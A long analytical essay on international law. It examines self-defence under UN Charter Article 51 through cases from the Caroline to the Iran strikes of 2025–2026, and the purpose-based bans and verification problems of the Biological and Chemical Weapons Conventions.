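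Members must report what they do in self-defence to the Security Council "immediately". A late or missing report does not make lawful force unlawful, but the ICJ has treated a failure to report as a sign that a state did not believe its own claim of self-defence. The duty also makes a government commit to a legal argument in writing, which others can criticise.

Finally, the right lasts only until the Council "has taken measures necessary to maintain international peace and security". The article does not specify who decides whether the measures are sufficient. The Council's August 1990 resolution imposing sanctions on Iraq for invading Kuwait also affirmed the right of self-defence, so the right does not end as soon as the Council acts. Iran went further in a letter the United Nations circulated in June 2025, claiming the right for as long as the Council failed in its primary responsibility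 and until Israel's attacks had ended.

The veto weakens this limit further. Under Article 27, each of the Council's five permanent members can block any non-procedural decision. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI of the Charter, but not when it votes on enforcement under Chapter VII. A permanent member can therefore veto measures against its own use of force. Khachatryan (2026) argues in *The Best Available Self-Defense* that when this happens, the right of self-defence has "nothing to be provisional toward" and states fall back on the older practice of self-help.

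### Necessity, proportionality and the *Caroline*

The requirements that self-defence be necessary and proportionate come from customary law, not the text of Article 51. Lawyers usually trace them to letters about the *Caroline*, an American steamer that supplied rebels in Upper Canada. In a night raid in December 1837 that killed an American, a British force crossed the Niagara River, seized the ship on the American side, set it on fire and sent it towards the falls.

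In 1841 Webster, writing for the United States, required Britain to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain also had to show that its men had done nothing unreasonable or excessive after crossing the river. The British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted this standard the following year and argued that the raid had met it, but the two governments never agreed on whether it had.

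Webster's first requirement became the test of necessity. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) explains that a state may use force only if peaceful alternatives, including diplomacy, are unavailable or exhausted. Webster's second requirement became proportionality, which limits the defender to the force it needs to stop and repel the attack. The response need not match the attack in weapons or casualties. A short bombardment may justify a longer operation against the guns that fired, but probably not the occupation of a province.

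The *Caroline* incident is an odd foundation for the modern law. States could lawfully go to war in 1837, and Webster was describing when a state could use force on a friendly neighbour's soil without going to war. The raid was also not a clear case of striking first, because the rebels had already taken up arms. Webster's standard owes much of its present authority to later use, notably at Nuremberg.

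### When the right begins

On the narrow reading, an attack must have begun before a state may use force in self-defence. The text supports this reading well, since Article 51 refers to an attack that "occurs", while Article 39 leaves it to the Security Council to deal with a mere "threat to the peace". Iran takes this position, and told the Council in a letter of 30 June 2025, circulated by the United Nations (2025), that the Charter allows self-defence "only if an armed attack occurs". The word "only" is Iran's addition, and the main dispute is whether Article 51 implies it. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing states, has also opposed any reinterpretation of the article. Under the narrow reading, an attack can begin when the bombers take off, so a government need not wait for the first bomb to land.

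The imminence reading also allows force against an attack that is about to happen. The United States and Britain hold this view, and Kofi Annan endorsed it as UN secretary-general in 2005, while insisting that more distant threats were a matter for the Security Council. It appeals mainly because few governments would accept a first attack they could prevent. But "imminent" can mean either that the attack will come very soon or that the last good chance to stop it will soon pass, even if the attack itself is years away. British and American lawyers have increasingly included the second meaning as one of several factors in the test.

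Supporters of the preventive reading would allow force against a danger that may develop later, without evidence that anyone is preparing an attack. Just Security attributes this view to some policy experts and says the American government has never adopted it. That is true of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the government justified by Iraq's breach of a Security Council ceasefire resolution. But President George W. Bush's 2002 National Security Strategy came close to adopting the view, because it called for a looser idea of imminence and for action even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. Anyone claiming that Article 51 covers a strike on another state's AI project would need to rely on the preventive reading.

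The best argument for preventive force is that a state required to wait may not survive a nuclear first strike. Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, gave the usual reply in an article quoted in The Tribune's *Araghchi asserts Iranian right to self-defense*. He wrote that if each state could attack on its own assessment of possible future threats, the ban on force would lose most of its practical meaning. Iran has an obvious interest in the point, but it is sound. Many states have the means to harm a neighbour, and the attacking government would be predicting for itself whether they ever will.

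### The court's review of self-defence claims

In the early 1980s the United States armed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and laid mines in Nicaraguan harbours. It said it was defending El Salvador, whose own rebels were receiving weapons through Nicaragua. It also argued before the ICJ that a court should not judge a continuing armed conflict, and withdrew after the ICJ decided to hear the case.

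The court ruled for Nicaragua in 1986. An American reservation prevented it from applying the Charter as a treaty, so it applied the customary law of self-defence. It held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. Sending armed bands across a border can be an armed attack if the scale and effects match those of an attack by regular troops, but supplying rebels with weapons is not. In collective self-defence, the victim must also declare that it has been attacked and ask for help, which El Salvador had not done in time. The American measures also failed the test of necessity, because they began months after El Salvador's army had beaten back the rebels' main offensive. The court did not decide whether a state may act against an imminent attack, since neither side had relied on that argument.

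Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, dissented. He thought the ruling would let a predatory government arm rebels in a neighbouring country while its victim's allies could do little in response. This is a serious objection to the court's distinction between sending fighters and supplying them, but it does not make any government the final judge of its own claim to self-defence.

The judges addressed that question through a 1956 treaty between the two countries, which allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. They contrasted it with a clause in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade that covers action a state "considers necessary". Because the 1956 treaty, unlike the trade clause, did not refer to the state's own opinion, the court could decide for itself whether the measures had been necessary.

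*Oil Platforms*, decided in 2003, was about two American attacks on Iranian platforms in the Persian Gulf during the Iran–Iraq War. The first, in October 1987, followed a missile strike on a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag. The second, in April 1988, followed the mining of an American frigate. The court held that a state claiming self-defence must prove that it was attacked and by whom, and that the American evidence against Iran was insufficient. It found no record that the United States had complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms, so it doubted that destroying them had been necessary. The April attack was part of a much larger operation against Iran's navy, which was out of proportion to the damage to one ship that had not sunk.

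The United States had asked for some discretion in judging what its security required. The judges refused, calling the requirement of necessity "strict and objective". Iran still lost its claim for compensation, because the court found no breach of the commercial treaty that gave it jurisdiction.

The court does not defer to governments on self-defence, but it can hear only cases that states have agreed to submit, and the *Oil Platforms* case took eleven years. In 1986 the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance with the Nicaragua judgment. Most self-defence claims never reach the court, so in practice the Council and other governments are left to respond.

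### Osirak and Resolution 487

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet in operation. Israel said Iraq intended to use it to make nuclear weapons, and that it had to strike before the reactor started because bombing it later could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, told the Security Council that the strike was self-defence under Article 51, and that the article's scope had to take account of nuclear weapons. Israel did not claim that Iraq was about to attack, and by its own estimate an Iraqi bomb was several years away.

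On 19 June, in Resolution 487, the Council unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the Charter. It also recognised Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme and to redress for the damage, but imposed no sanctions.

The Council's members had different reasons. Britain's ambassador, using Webster's words, said there had been no instant or overwhelming necessity. Just Security quotes an American statement that there was no evidence Iraq was planning an attack, and that "the military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" was not a sufficient basis for defensive force. But Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, told the Council that her government's view rested only on Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means. On her account, the same raid might have been lawful after enough failed diplomacy. Resolution 487 is therefore good evidence that states rejected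 Israel's claim, but weaker evidence that they all rejected preventive force in principle.

The episode also shows how hard the underlying forecast is, since historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or drove Saddam Hussein to start a larger programme in secret.

### The letters on Iran, June 2025

On 13 June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and missile sites and some of the people working on the nuclear programme. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, explained the operation to the Council in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon, 2025). He wrote of an "existential and imminent threat", saying that intelligence had confirmed Iran was speeding up secret work on a weapon and that this was "the last window of opportunity" to stop it. He called the operation a last resort in an ongoing armed conflict, but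 did not mention Article 51 or use the word self-defence.

Unlike Blum, Sa'ar could point to earlier attacks, because Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in April and October 2024. That gave him an argument even under the narrow reading, provided those attacks and the 2025 operation were part of one continuing conflict. If the attacks had ended in October, a reply eight months later looks more like a reprisal, which modern law forbids. He also wrote that Iran was "substantially involved" in attacks by groups such as Hezbollah. This resembles the UN's definition of aggression, which the ICJ used in 1986, but the court held that weapons and supplies alone were not enough. His figure of 10,000 new missiles "within the next three years" fits poorly with a claim of imminence, unless imminence refers to the last chance to act.

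The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear facilities on 22 June 2025 and reported the strikes five days later in *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (United Nations, 2025). The diplomat Dorothy Shea described the strikes as collective self-defence of Israel and added that they had "advanced vital United States interests in eliminating Iran’s nuclear programme". She wrote of a "potential nuclear device" but never called the threat imminent. Just Security found the collective self-defence claim unconvincing, partly because Shea had not specified which Iranian attack on Israel the strikes were responding to, a point it repeated in 2026. Apart from its references to earlier attacks, her case is close to the preventive reading and hard to reconcile with the American statement on Osirak about military capacity.

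Iran made the comparison itself by citing Resolution 487 in its complaint to the secretary-general, according to The New Region's *Iran urges UN to ‘condemn’ Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025).

### The war of 2026

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, on a much larger scale. Khachatryan counts nearly 900 strikes in the first twelve hours, which killed Iran's Supreme Leader and many of its senior commanders. Israel and the United States both wrote to the Security Council on 10 March, ten days into the war, which is hard to reconcile with the Charter's requirement to report self-defence measures "immediately".

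The American ambassador, Michael Waltz, wrote in *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (United Nations, 2026) that the operation's purposes were to protect American forces in the region, keep commerce moving through the Strait of Hormuz and protect allies. This time he mentioned imminence, but argued that any assessment of it must consider decades of Iranian conduct, starting with the seizure of the American embassy in 1979. He also called the operation "the latest stage in the ongoing international armed conflict" that the United States had reported in 2025.

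Just Security rejects that last claim, under which the United States would not need to identify a new armed attack, because the existence of an armed conflict determines which rules govern the fighting, not whether a state was entitled to resume it. The American defence secretary had also announced in June 2025 that a ceasefire had ended the war. On necessity, Waltz wrote that peaceful measures had been exhausted, but Omani mediators had said shortly before the attack that technical talks would continue the following week. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had also recently said that Iran was not enriching uranium.

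Israel said in June 2025 that it was acting in the last window of opportunity, and eight months later it made much the same argument. In a letter quoted in *The attack on Iran at the UN* (Meletis, 2026), Sa'ar wrote that without immediate action Iran's capabilities "would soon have reached a stage" at which Israel could no longer defend itself effectively. Both statements could be true if Iran had rebuilt quickly. But a government is not much constrained by a deadline that it sets from its own intelligence and can set again.

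Other states were divided, and many avoided the legal question. *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns* (United Nations) summarises the Council's emergency meeting on the first day. Iran's delegate said the attack met "none of the criteria of lawful self-defence". Russia and Pakistan condemned it, and China called it shocking that the attack came during negotiations. Colombia said no state could claim a right to attack another to change its government. In the summary, France and Britain criticised Tehran and did not defend the strikes as lawful. Just Security reports that Britain and Spain at first restricted military cooperation with the United States. However, Eghtesad Online's *Iran rejects UK’s self-defense excuse for complicity with US* (2026) reports that by 8 March Iran was protesting against a British claim of collective self-defence.

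Iran had meanwhile fired on targets across the Gulf, and Bahrain wrote to the Council on behalf of the states that were hit. On 11 March the Council adopted *Resolution 2817 (2026)* (UN Security Council, 2026) by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. Khachatryan notes that the resolution demanded an end to Iran's attacks on seven Arab states but did not mention the strikes of 28 February. He attributes the omission to the veto and does not take it as a finding that those strikes were lawful. The United States had been willing to vote against Israel in 1981, but in 2026 it was fighting alongside Israel and could have vetoed any resolution that condemned them both.

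Khachatryan accepts that Iran was acting in self-defence when it first struck back at Israeli and American forces. He does not accept this for Iran's drone strikes on a gas complex in Abu Dhabi, a Saudi pipeline and a hotel in Dubai, because the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had not attacked Iran. Iran's delegate had told the Council that Iran would target only American bases and assets.

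A ceasefire began on 8 April and broke down on 7 July, when Iranian forces struck three tankers and the United States bombed Iran the same night. In Khachatryan's view, the ceasefire had ended the original armed attack, so neither side could use force again unless it suffered a new one. Breaking a ceasefire entitles the other side to take only unarmed countermeasures. At the end of August, American forces attacked the Iranian island of Larak, and Iran hit American bases in Jordan in reply. Iran described its strikes to the Security Council as "defensive and proportionate", according to Mehr News' *Iran condemns US strike on Larak in letter to UN* (2026). If the American attack was already over, Iran's reply is open to the same objection as the American bombing in July.

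## The Biological Weapons Convention: agents judged by what they are for

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no exception for self-defence, unlike the UN Charter's ban on force. A party may not keep biological weapons to deter an attack, or use them in reply to one. Purpose matters in deciding whether an item is banned at all, so the same bacteria can be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in an arsenal.

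The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of biological weapons in war, but states could still make and store them, and some reserved a right to retaliate with them. Goldblat (1997), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, describes how talks on a joint ban on biological and chemical weapons stalled in the late 1960s. Britain and a few other Western countries proposed dealing with biological weapons first. In November 1969 the United States renounced its own biological weapons without waiting for a treaty. The convention, the first treaty to abolish an entire category of arms, opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

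### The two limbs of Article I

Article I, which the National Academies Press reprints, commits each party "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" two groups of things. The first is microbes, other biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The second is weapons, delivery systems and other equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

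The article's list of verbs starts with "develop", so it does not restrict research. Goldblat suggests that this was because civilian research is hard to tell apart from military research, whether defensive or offensive. But he adds that research and development are also hard to separate in biology, since a country can develop a warfare agent in a research laboratory.

The verbs also omit "use", because the Geneva Protocol covers it. Iran proposed adding it in 1996, but many parties feared that one amendment would invite others. The parties settled for a statement that use is "effectively a violation of Article I" (Zanders 2001, *Challenges to Disarmament Regimes*).

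During the negotiations, governments clarified two of the three permitted purposes. "Prophylactic" covers medical work such as diagnosis, therapy and immunisation. "Protective" covers masks, protective clothing, filters, detectors and decontamination equipment, but not holding agents for defence, retaliation or deterrence. Nobody clarified "other peaceful purposes", though Goldblat assumes it includes scientific experiments.

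The sensible reading of "of types and in quantities" is that the holder must be able to justify both the type and the quantity of a stock. On a very literal reading, a stock is unlawful only if neither can be justified, which would defeat the treaty by letting a state keep tonnes of any microbe that also has a medical use. The word "justification" seems to put the burden on the holder, as an exception would. In practice the burden is light, because parties do not have to declare which agents they hold, how much they have or what they do with them.

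The clause on weapons depends on the word "designed", which caused a dispute when Switzerland ratified the convention. The Swiss government reserved the right to decide for itself which items the clause covered. The United States objected, arguing that the clause covers any item whose design shows either that it could have only the banned use or that its makers intended it to be capable of that use. Goldblat remarks that few items would meet either test.

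### Why the drafters did not write a list

Lawyers call the Convention's wording on agents the *general purpose criterion*. It covers every agent, known or unknown, unless its type and quantity fit a permitted purpose. An early version appears in West Germany's 1954 promise not to make biological or chemical weapons, which exempted quantities within peaceful civilian needs. Britain's 1969 draft convention applied the idea to all parties, banning agents whose types and quantities had no independent peaceful justification. It also banned research aimed at producing weapons, but the final text dropped this ban.

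A list of banned microbes would have caused two problems. Most of the agents that worry soldiers also cause natural disease, so doctors need samples to diagnose it and to develop vaccines. An absolute ban would have stopped that work, and a ban with medical exemptions would again have depended on purpose. The list would also have left out agents that scientists discovered or made later. Zanders notes that researchers announced major breakthroughs in genetic engineering between the end of the negotiations in 1972 and the treaty's entry into force three years later. The purpose criterion covered the results without any amendment, as later review conferences confirmed. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses the same criterion for chemicals.

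To achieve this breadth, the drafters left out any numerical limit on quantities. The parties have never agreed on standards for how much different states may need for different purposes. A limit might be workable for a single vaccine factory, but a general limit would be too generous for a small laboratory and too strict for a large manufacturer.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet government was one of the convention's three depositaries, which keep the official text and ratification records. It was expanding the largest biological weapons programme in history while telling the other parties that it possessed no banned agents or weapons. Much of the work took place in institutes under Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise.

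In the spring of 1979, anthrax accidentally released from a military laboratory killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Because anthrax also occurs naturally, outsiders could not easily disprove that claim without visiting the site. The United States raised the matter with Moscow, but a formal complaint under Article VI of the convention would have gone to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

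Better evidence came from people who had worked inside the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in April 1992 and soon afterwards admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Under a September 1992 agreement, Russia, Britain and the United States began visiting one another's sites, but the visits stopped in the mid-1990s before Western experts had seen the main Russian military laboratories. Zanders wrote in 2001 that doubts persisted about whether the programme had ended, and the American government has continued to accuse Russia since.

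The Soviet programme secretly violated the convention rather than exploiting a loophole in it. Moscow never argued that its weapons were protective or that Article I allowed them, and no plausible reading of the article would have supported either claim. The wording still made concealment easier, because the convention permitted work on dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes and did not require states to declare it. A weapons institute could therefore explain its buildings, staff and equipment as part of peaceful research. A ban on listed agents would have made that explanation harder to give, but only with inspections, which the parties had not agreed to in 1972.

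### The American biodefence projects disclosed in 2001

On 4 September 2001 the New York Times reported on three secret American projects from the previous few years. The Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a model of a Soviet bomblet, a small bomb for spreading germs. A Pentagon agency had built a small plant from commercially available equipment to find out whether terrorists could do so unnoticed. The plant made only harmless microbes. Another Pentagon agency planned to reproduce a modified pathogen strain that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the American vaccine worked against it.

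The American government said that all three projects were defensive and therefore lawful. It argued that nobody can design a good detector, filter or vaccine without knowing what it must stop, that the Soviet programme showed the threat was real, and that the quantities were tiny compared with an arsenal. Critics, including former American arms control officials, replied that building a weapon is not a protective activity, whatever the builder wants to learn from it. They also pointed out that the United States had left the projects out of the annual declarations that parties exchange, and would have been alarmed to discover similar work in Russia or Iran.

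The altered strain falls under the part of the ban that covers agents. Testing a vaccine is a prophylactic purpose, and a laboratory needs very little of a strain to do it, so the United States has a good case on quantity. The type is more debatable, because the justification depends on someone else having the strain. If a published report is enough evidence of that, the justification covers this strain but not strains that the defenders devise themselves. If it covered those too, almost any new pathogen would qualify, since creating it would create the threat to be studied.

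The plant is the easiest to defend. The microbes it made were harmless and had an obvious peaceful justification. Its equipment was for growing microbes, not for using them against anyone, so the part of the ban that covers weapons hardly applies. A similar plant making dangerous agents would be harder to defend.

The bomblet falls under the clause on weapons, where the American case is much weaker because the words "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" appear only in the clause on agents. A defender of the project can answer that the weapons clause also depends on purpose, since it includes the phrase "for hostile purposes", and the CIA designed its model for measurement, not attack. A defender can also argue that the model lacked some parts of a real weapon, and that "such agents" in the weapons clause means agents without a peaceful justification, which the tests did not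 use.

None of these answers is convincing. "Designed to use" describes what an object is built to do, not what its owner put in it on a particular day, and the original Soviet design had no function except to spread germs in war. The clause also says "or in armed conflict", which suggests that the drafters did not want it to depend on "hostile purposes" alone. The argument from missing parts is stronger, because an object that could never work is arguably not a weapon, but the article also bans development, which includes the stages before a weapon is complete. The small scale of the project does not help either, since the clause on weapons does not mention quantity.

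The American reply to Switzerland is awkward for both sides. It covered items whose only possible use was the banned one, and a government could say that its model had another use, which was study. But anyone can study any weapon, so if study counts, this test excludes nothing. The alternative test is whether the makers intended the item to be capable of the banned use. That depends on how complete the model was, and the government did not publish enough for outsiders to judge.

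According to the press reports, officials in the Clinton administration had disagreed about the bomblet. Some thought its defensive aim made it lawful, while others held that the treaty banned any such bomb. The lawyers who approved it worked in secret, so the US government was in effect deciding for itself what this part of the treaty covered, which it had refused to let Switzerland do. No party lodged a formal complaint and the convention has no court, so it remains unsettled whether a defender may build the weapon it wants to defend against. A similar question arises when proposed bans on AI exempt defensive research.

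### What an inspector could learn

Goldblat is right that hostile intentions, "like any other intentions, cannot be verified", but the convention refers to types, quantities and design, which are at least partly visible. Each visible sign, however, has more than one explanation.

A large *quantity* of a dangerous agent that matches no medical programme is strong evidence of a violation, but a small quantity does not rule one out, because a state can increase it quickly. For the same reason, inspectors cannot keep accounts of biological material as they do in some other areas of arms control. Zanders adds that improvements in industrial production let smaller installations do the same work, so a plant's size is now weaker evidence of its purpose.

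The best example of a quantity test comes from Iraq. In 1995 UN inspectors showed that the country had imported far more biological supplies than its hospitals could have used. The Iraqi government could not explain the difference, and in July it admitted having had an offensive programme. This was an objective test of purpose, but the inspectors worked under Security Council resolutions passed after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War. Those resolutions gave them rights of access that no government has accepted under the convention.

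*Secrecy* is a reason to ask questions, but it is weak evidence of an offensive programme. Such a programme needs secrecy, but drug companies also hide their processes from competitors, and defence ministries hide gaps in their protection from enemies. *Equipment* is also a poor guide because, according to Zanders, virtually all the technology needed for biological weapons is dual use. Items made for delivering agents are more revealing, which is one reason the bomblet caused more trouble than the plant.

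*Military ownership* is an unreliable sign of a weapons programme. Armies run ordinary laboratories to vaccinate and protect their soldiers, while the Soviet programme hid in civilian institutes. In 2022 Russia cited American defence funding as evidence against biological laboratories in Ukraine, which the United States and Ukraine described as public health facilities. CBW Events, which publishes daily reports on the convention's meetings, records that Russia obtained a formal consultative meeting that September. The parties did not agree on a conclusion, and in November Russia failed to get the Security Council to set up an investigation. Cuba had used the same procedure in 1997, after accusing the United States of attacking it with an insect pest. Nobody asked for an on-site inspection, and the final report reached no definite conclusion either.

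These signs are more useful together than alone. An inspector who knows a site's declared purpose can assess whether its stocks, equipment, staff and publications fit that purpose. This requires both declarations and a right to visit.

### The collapse of the protocol in 2001

The parties tried to create both. According to FAS, they agreed in 1986 to exchange data voluntarily, formed an expert group on verification in 1991, and held a special conference in 1994 that set up the Ad Hoc Group. The group was to negotiate a protocol, an additional treaty that would strengthen the convention.

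The general purpose criterion caused difficulties in these talks as well. A 1997 report by the BWC Ad Hoc Group shows that "Definitions of Terms and Objective Criteria" had become a separate subject of negotiation. Russia wanted definitions and threshold quantities, which would have given inspectors something to measure. Western governments accepted a list of agents for deciding what states had to declare, but feared that definitions would narrow Article I and that a threshold would become an allowance. Both sides had a point, because a threshold makes violations above it easier to identify but makes smaller quantities harder to challenge.

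By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had put forward a complete text with declarations, visits and investigations. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it and said that no redrafting would make it acceptable. He argued that it would neither improve confidence in compliance nor stop a country seeking weapons, and that it would put American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. Since the group worked by consensus, the negotiations ended. At the review conference that December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate. The delegates could not agree and suspended the conference for a year.

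Mahley was right that visits could not prove the absence of a weapons programme. But supporters of the protocol wanted only to make cheating harder and false accusations easier to answer. Visits could help with that if they had some chance of finding a discrepancy, even though a clean visit would prove little. The draft would also have required declarations about biodefence programmes, and when the press disclosed the American projects six weeks later, critics suspected that Washington had wanted to protect them. The timing is consistent with that suspicion, but American officials and drug companies had been objecting to visits for years, so the projects may not have been the deciding factor.

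### The working group in 2026

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the Ninth Review Conference created a working group on strengthening the convention. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes where the group stood before its August session. The group works by consensus and covers seven subjects, including compliance and verification. Most delegations broadly support the draft report, but Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States has questioned its references to "legally-binding" measures.

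About half the draft was agreed by the end of the December 2025 session, and the February session made only modest progress. By the end of August the figure was 93.5 per cent, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), although this includes passages that delegates have accepted only informally. All of it is provisional, since no state has to keep to the agreed parts if the report as a whole fails.

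On 21 August the delegates went back to Article I to agree on what future verification talks should discuss. In a transcript published by the United Nations, the Dutch diplomat who led the consultations said that three new paragraphs followed the article's structure. They cover prohibited activities, then agents and toxins with their quantities, and then equipment and means of delivery. He said he had kept them general to avoid prescribing what the experts should discuss. The compromise puts the old questions about quantity and design on the agenda but does not answer them.

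Even a complete agreement would not create inspections. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) recommends setting up another group, open to all parties, to develop verification measures. The measures would have to produce credible evidence of compliance or violation while protecting national security information and trade secrets, the two interests Mahley invoked. The new group would normally report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032, though a special conference could consider its work earlier.

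The working group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the parties are due to consider its report at the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. They still disagree about the role of consensus in the new bodies. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he remained optimistic, but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

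## The Chemical Weapons Convention: a purpose test with lists and a police exception

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses the same general purpose criterion as the biological treaty, but it also requires declarations and inspections, which the biological treaty still lacks. It opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in April 1997, and 193 states belong to it. Under Article I they may never make, hold, transfer or use chemical weapons, even in self-defence or retaliation.

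The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections. It can do this largely because the drafters attached lists of particular chemicals to a ban that does not depend on any list.

### The definition and the schedules

Article II.1 defines chemical weapons to include all toxic chemicals, and the precursors used to make them, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", provided the "types and quantities" are consistent with the permitted purpose. The definition also covers munitions and devices specifically designed to do harm with toxic chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for use with those munitions and devices. Each of these counts as a weapon on its own, so a state cannot avoid the definition by storing chemicals and shells separately.

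Under the Convention, a chemical is toxic if its action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. This definition covers many ordinary industrial products. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that toxic chemicals are prohibited by default unless the holder has a permitted purpose for them.

The word "intended" refers to a state of mind, but the condition about types and quantities provides an objective test of purpose. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this the principle of consistency. A government that says it holds a nerve agent for medical research cannot keep hundreds of tonnes of it, whatever its officials intend. The convention also rules out the very literal reading that the biological treaty allows, because the purpose, type and quantity must all fit.

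The lists, called schedules, are in an annex. According to *Fundamental Provisions*, published by National Authority CWC, the Indian body that administers the convention, the drafters chose the chemicals by toxicity, history of use in warfare and commercial utility. Schedule 1 contains agents with almost no use except as weapons, such as sarin. A state may hold no more than one tonne of these in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedule 2 consists largely of important precursors that also have some commercial use, and Schedule 3 of chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Governments must declare the plants that handle listed chemicals above certain quantities, and OPCW inspectors can visit them.

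These duties do not depend on anyone's intentions. If a plant makes a Schedule 2 chemical above the threshold and its government fails to declare it, the government is in breach even if all of the chemical goes to legitimate customers. With only a purpose test, inspectors would have to judge the purpose of each of thousands of factories, and the factories would not know which products to report. The one-tonne ceiling is also activity-based, since it applies whatever a state's reason for wanting more.

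People may mistake the schedules for the whole ban, so the annex states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The Novichok nerve agents were on no schedule in 2018, when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury, but the general definition already made that use unlawful. The parties added them to Schedule 1 the following year, which brought them under the ceiling and the duty to declare. The Trench observes that Russia tends to emphasise the schedules over the general criterion. That approach comes close to treating unlisted chemicals as permitted.

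### Chlorine in Syria

Chlorine is not on any of the schedules. The world produces more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, according to The Trench, and that volume would overwhelm any inspection system. The negotiators also did not expect anyone to use it as a weapon again.

Syria joined the convention in 2013. On 1 October 2016, two chlorine cylinders reportedly fell near a field hospital in Kafr Zeita, Syria. The OPCW (2022) concluded that the attackers had used an industrial chlorine cylinder as a weapon. A separate team, which the parties created in 2018 to identify those responsible for such attacks in Syria, then investigated the case, and the OPCW (2026) issued the team's report in January. According to the summary in the *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine* (Permanent Representation of Ukraine to the OPCW, 2026), a Syrian air force helicopter dropped the cylinder, injuring dozens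 of civilians.

In 1915 Germany could argue that its chlorine was lawful because it was released from cylinders, not projectiles. The 1993 definition rules out that argument because it covers the chemical itself, however an army delivers it. The definition treats chlorine as a weapon when it is meant to injure people, but not when it is meant for a waterworks.

But the purpose test did not help anyone find the cylinder beforehand. In a correction to the January report, the OPCW (2026) noted that industrial gas cylinders "are intended for multiple uses". The convention bans chlorine weapons as completely as it bans sarin, but inspectors are much more likely to find sarin.

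### The permitted purposes

Article II.9 lists four kinds of permitted purpose:

- Industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical "or other peaceful purposes". This covers the waterworks.
- Protective purposes "directly related" to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks.
- Military purposes that have no connection with chemical weapons and do not depend on toxicity "as a method of warfare". An army may fuel a rocket with a poisonous propellant because it wants the thrust, not the poison.
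- "Law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes".

Law enforcement is the difficult exception because it allows a government to use a chemical for its effect on people who have not consented. The convention does not define the term. *New Technologies and the Loophole in the Convention* (1994), an editorial in a journal edited by Matthew Meselson and Julian Perry Robinson, asked whose law this meant, who could enforce it and where. It traced the problem to the end of the negotiations. The chairman's original text had permitted "domestic law enforcement and domestic riot control". Some states wanted to protect uses of disabling chemicals that went beyond ordinary policing, and one needed to protect its practice of executing prisoners with toxic chemicals. The negotiators faced an August 1992 deadline and settled on a phrase in which "domestic" no longer qualifies "law enforcement".

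The convention defines a riot control agent as any unlisted chemical that rapidly causes irritation or disabling physical effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. Tear gas is the usual example. States must declare which chemicals they hold for riot control, but they need not even name those they hold for other kinds of law enforcement. The convention expressly bans only Schedule 1 chemicals for police use. A government could therefore keep a secret stock of a much stronger drug, and other states could not check whether its type and quantity fitted the claimed purpose.

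### Tear gas as a "method of warfare"

Article I.5, in the text published by the Alva Myrdal Centre, obliges each party "not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare". The clause looks unnecessary because tear gas causes temporary incapacitation, so it seems to be a toxic chemical under Article II, and using it against enemy soldiers is not a permitted purpose.

Stephen Ledogar, an American ambassador, told the Senate in April 1994 that the convention deals with riot control agents separately and bans their use as a method of warfare, but that "they themselves are not considered chemical weapons". On this reading, Article I.5 is the only limit on what a state may do with tear gas, apart from the duty to declare it.

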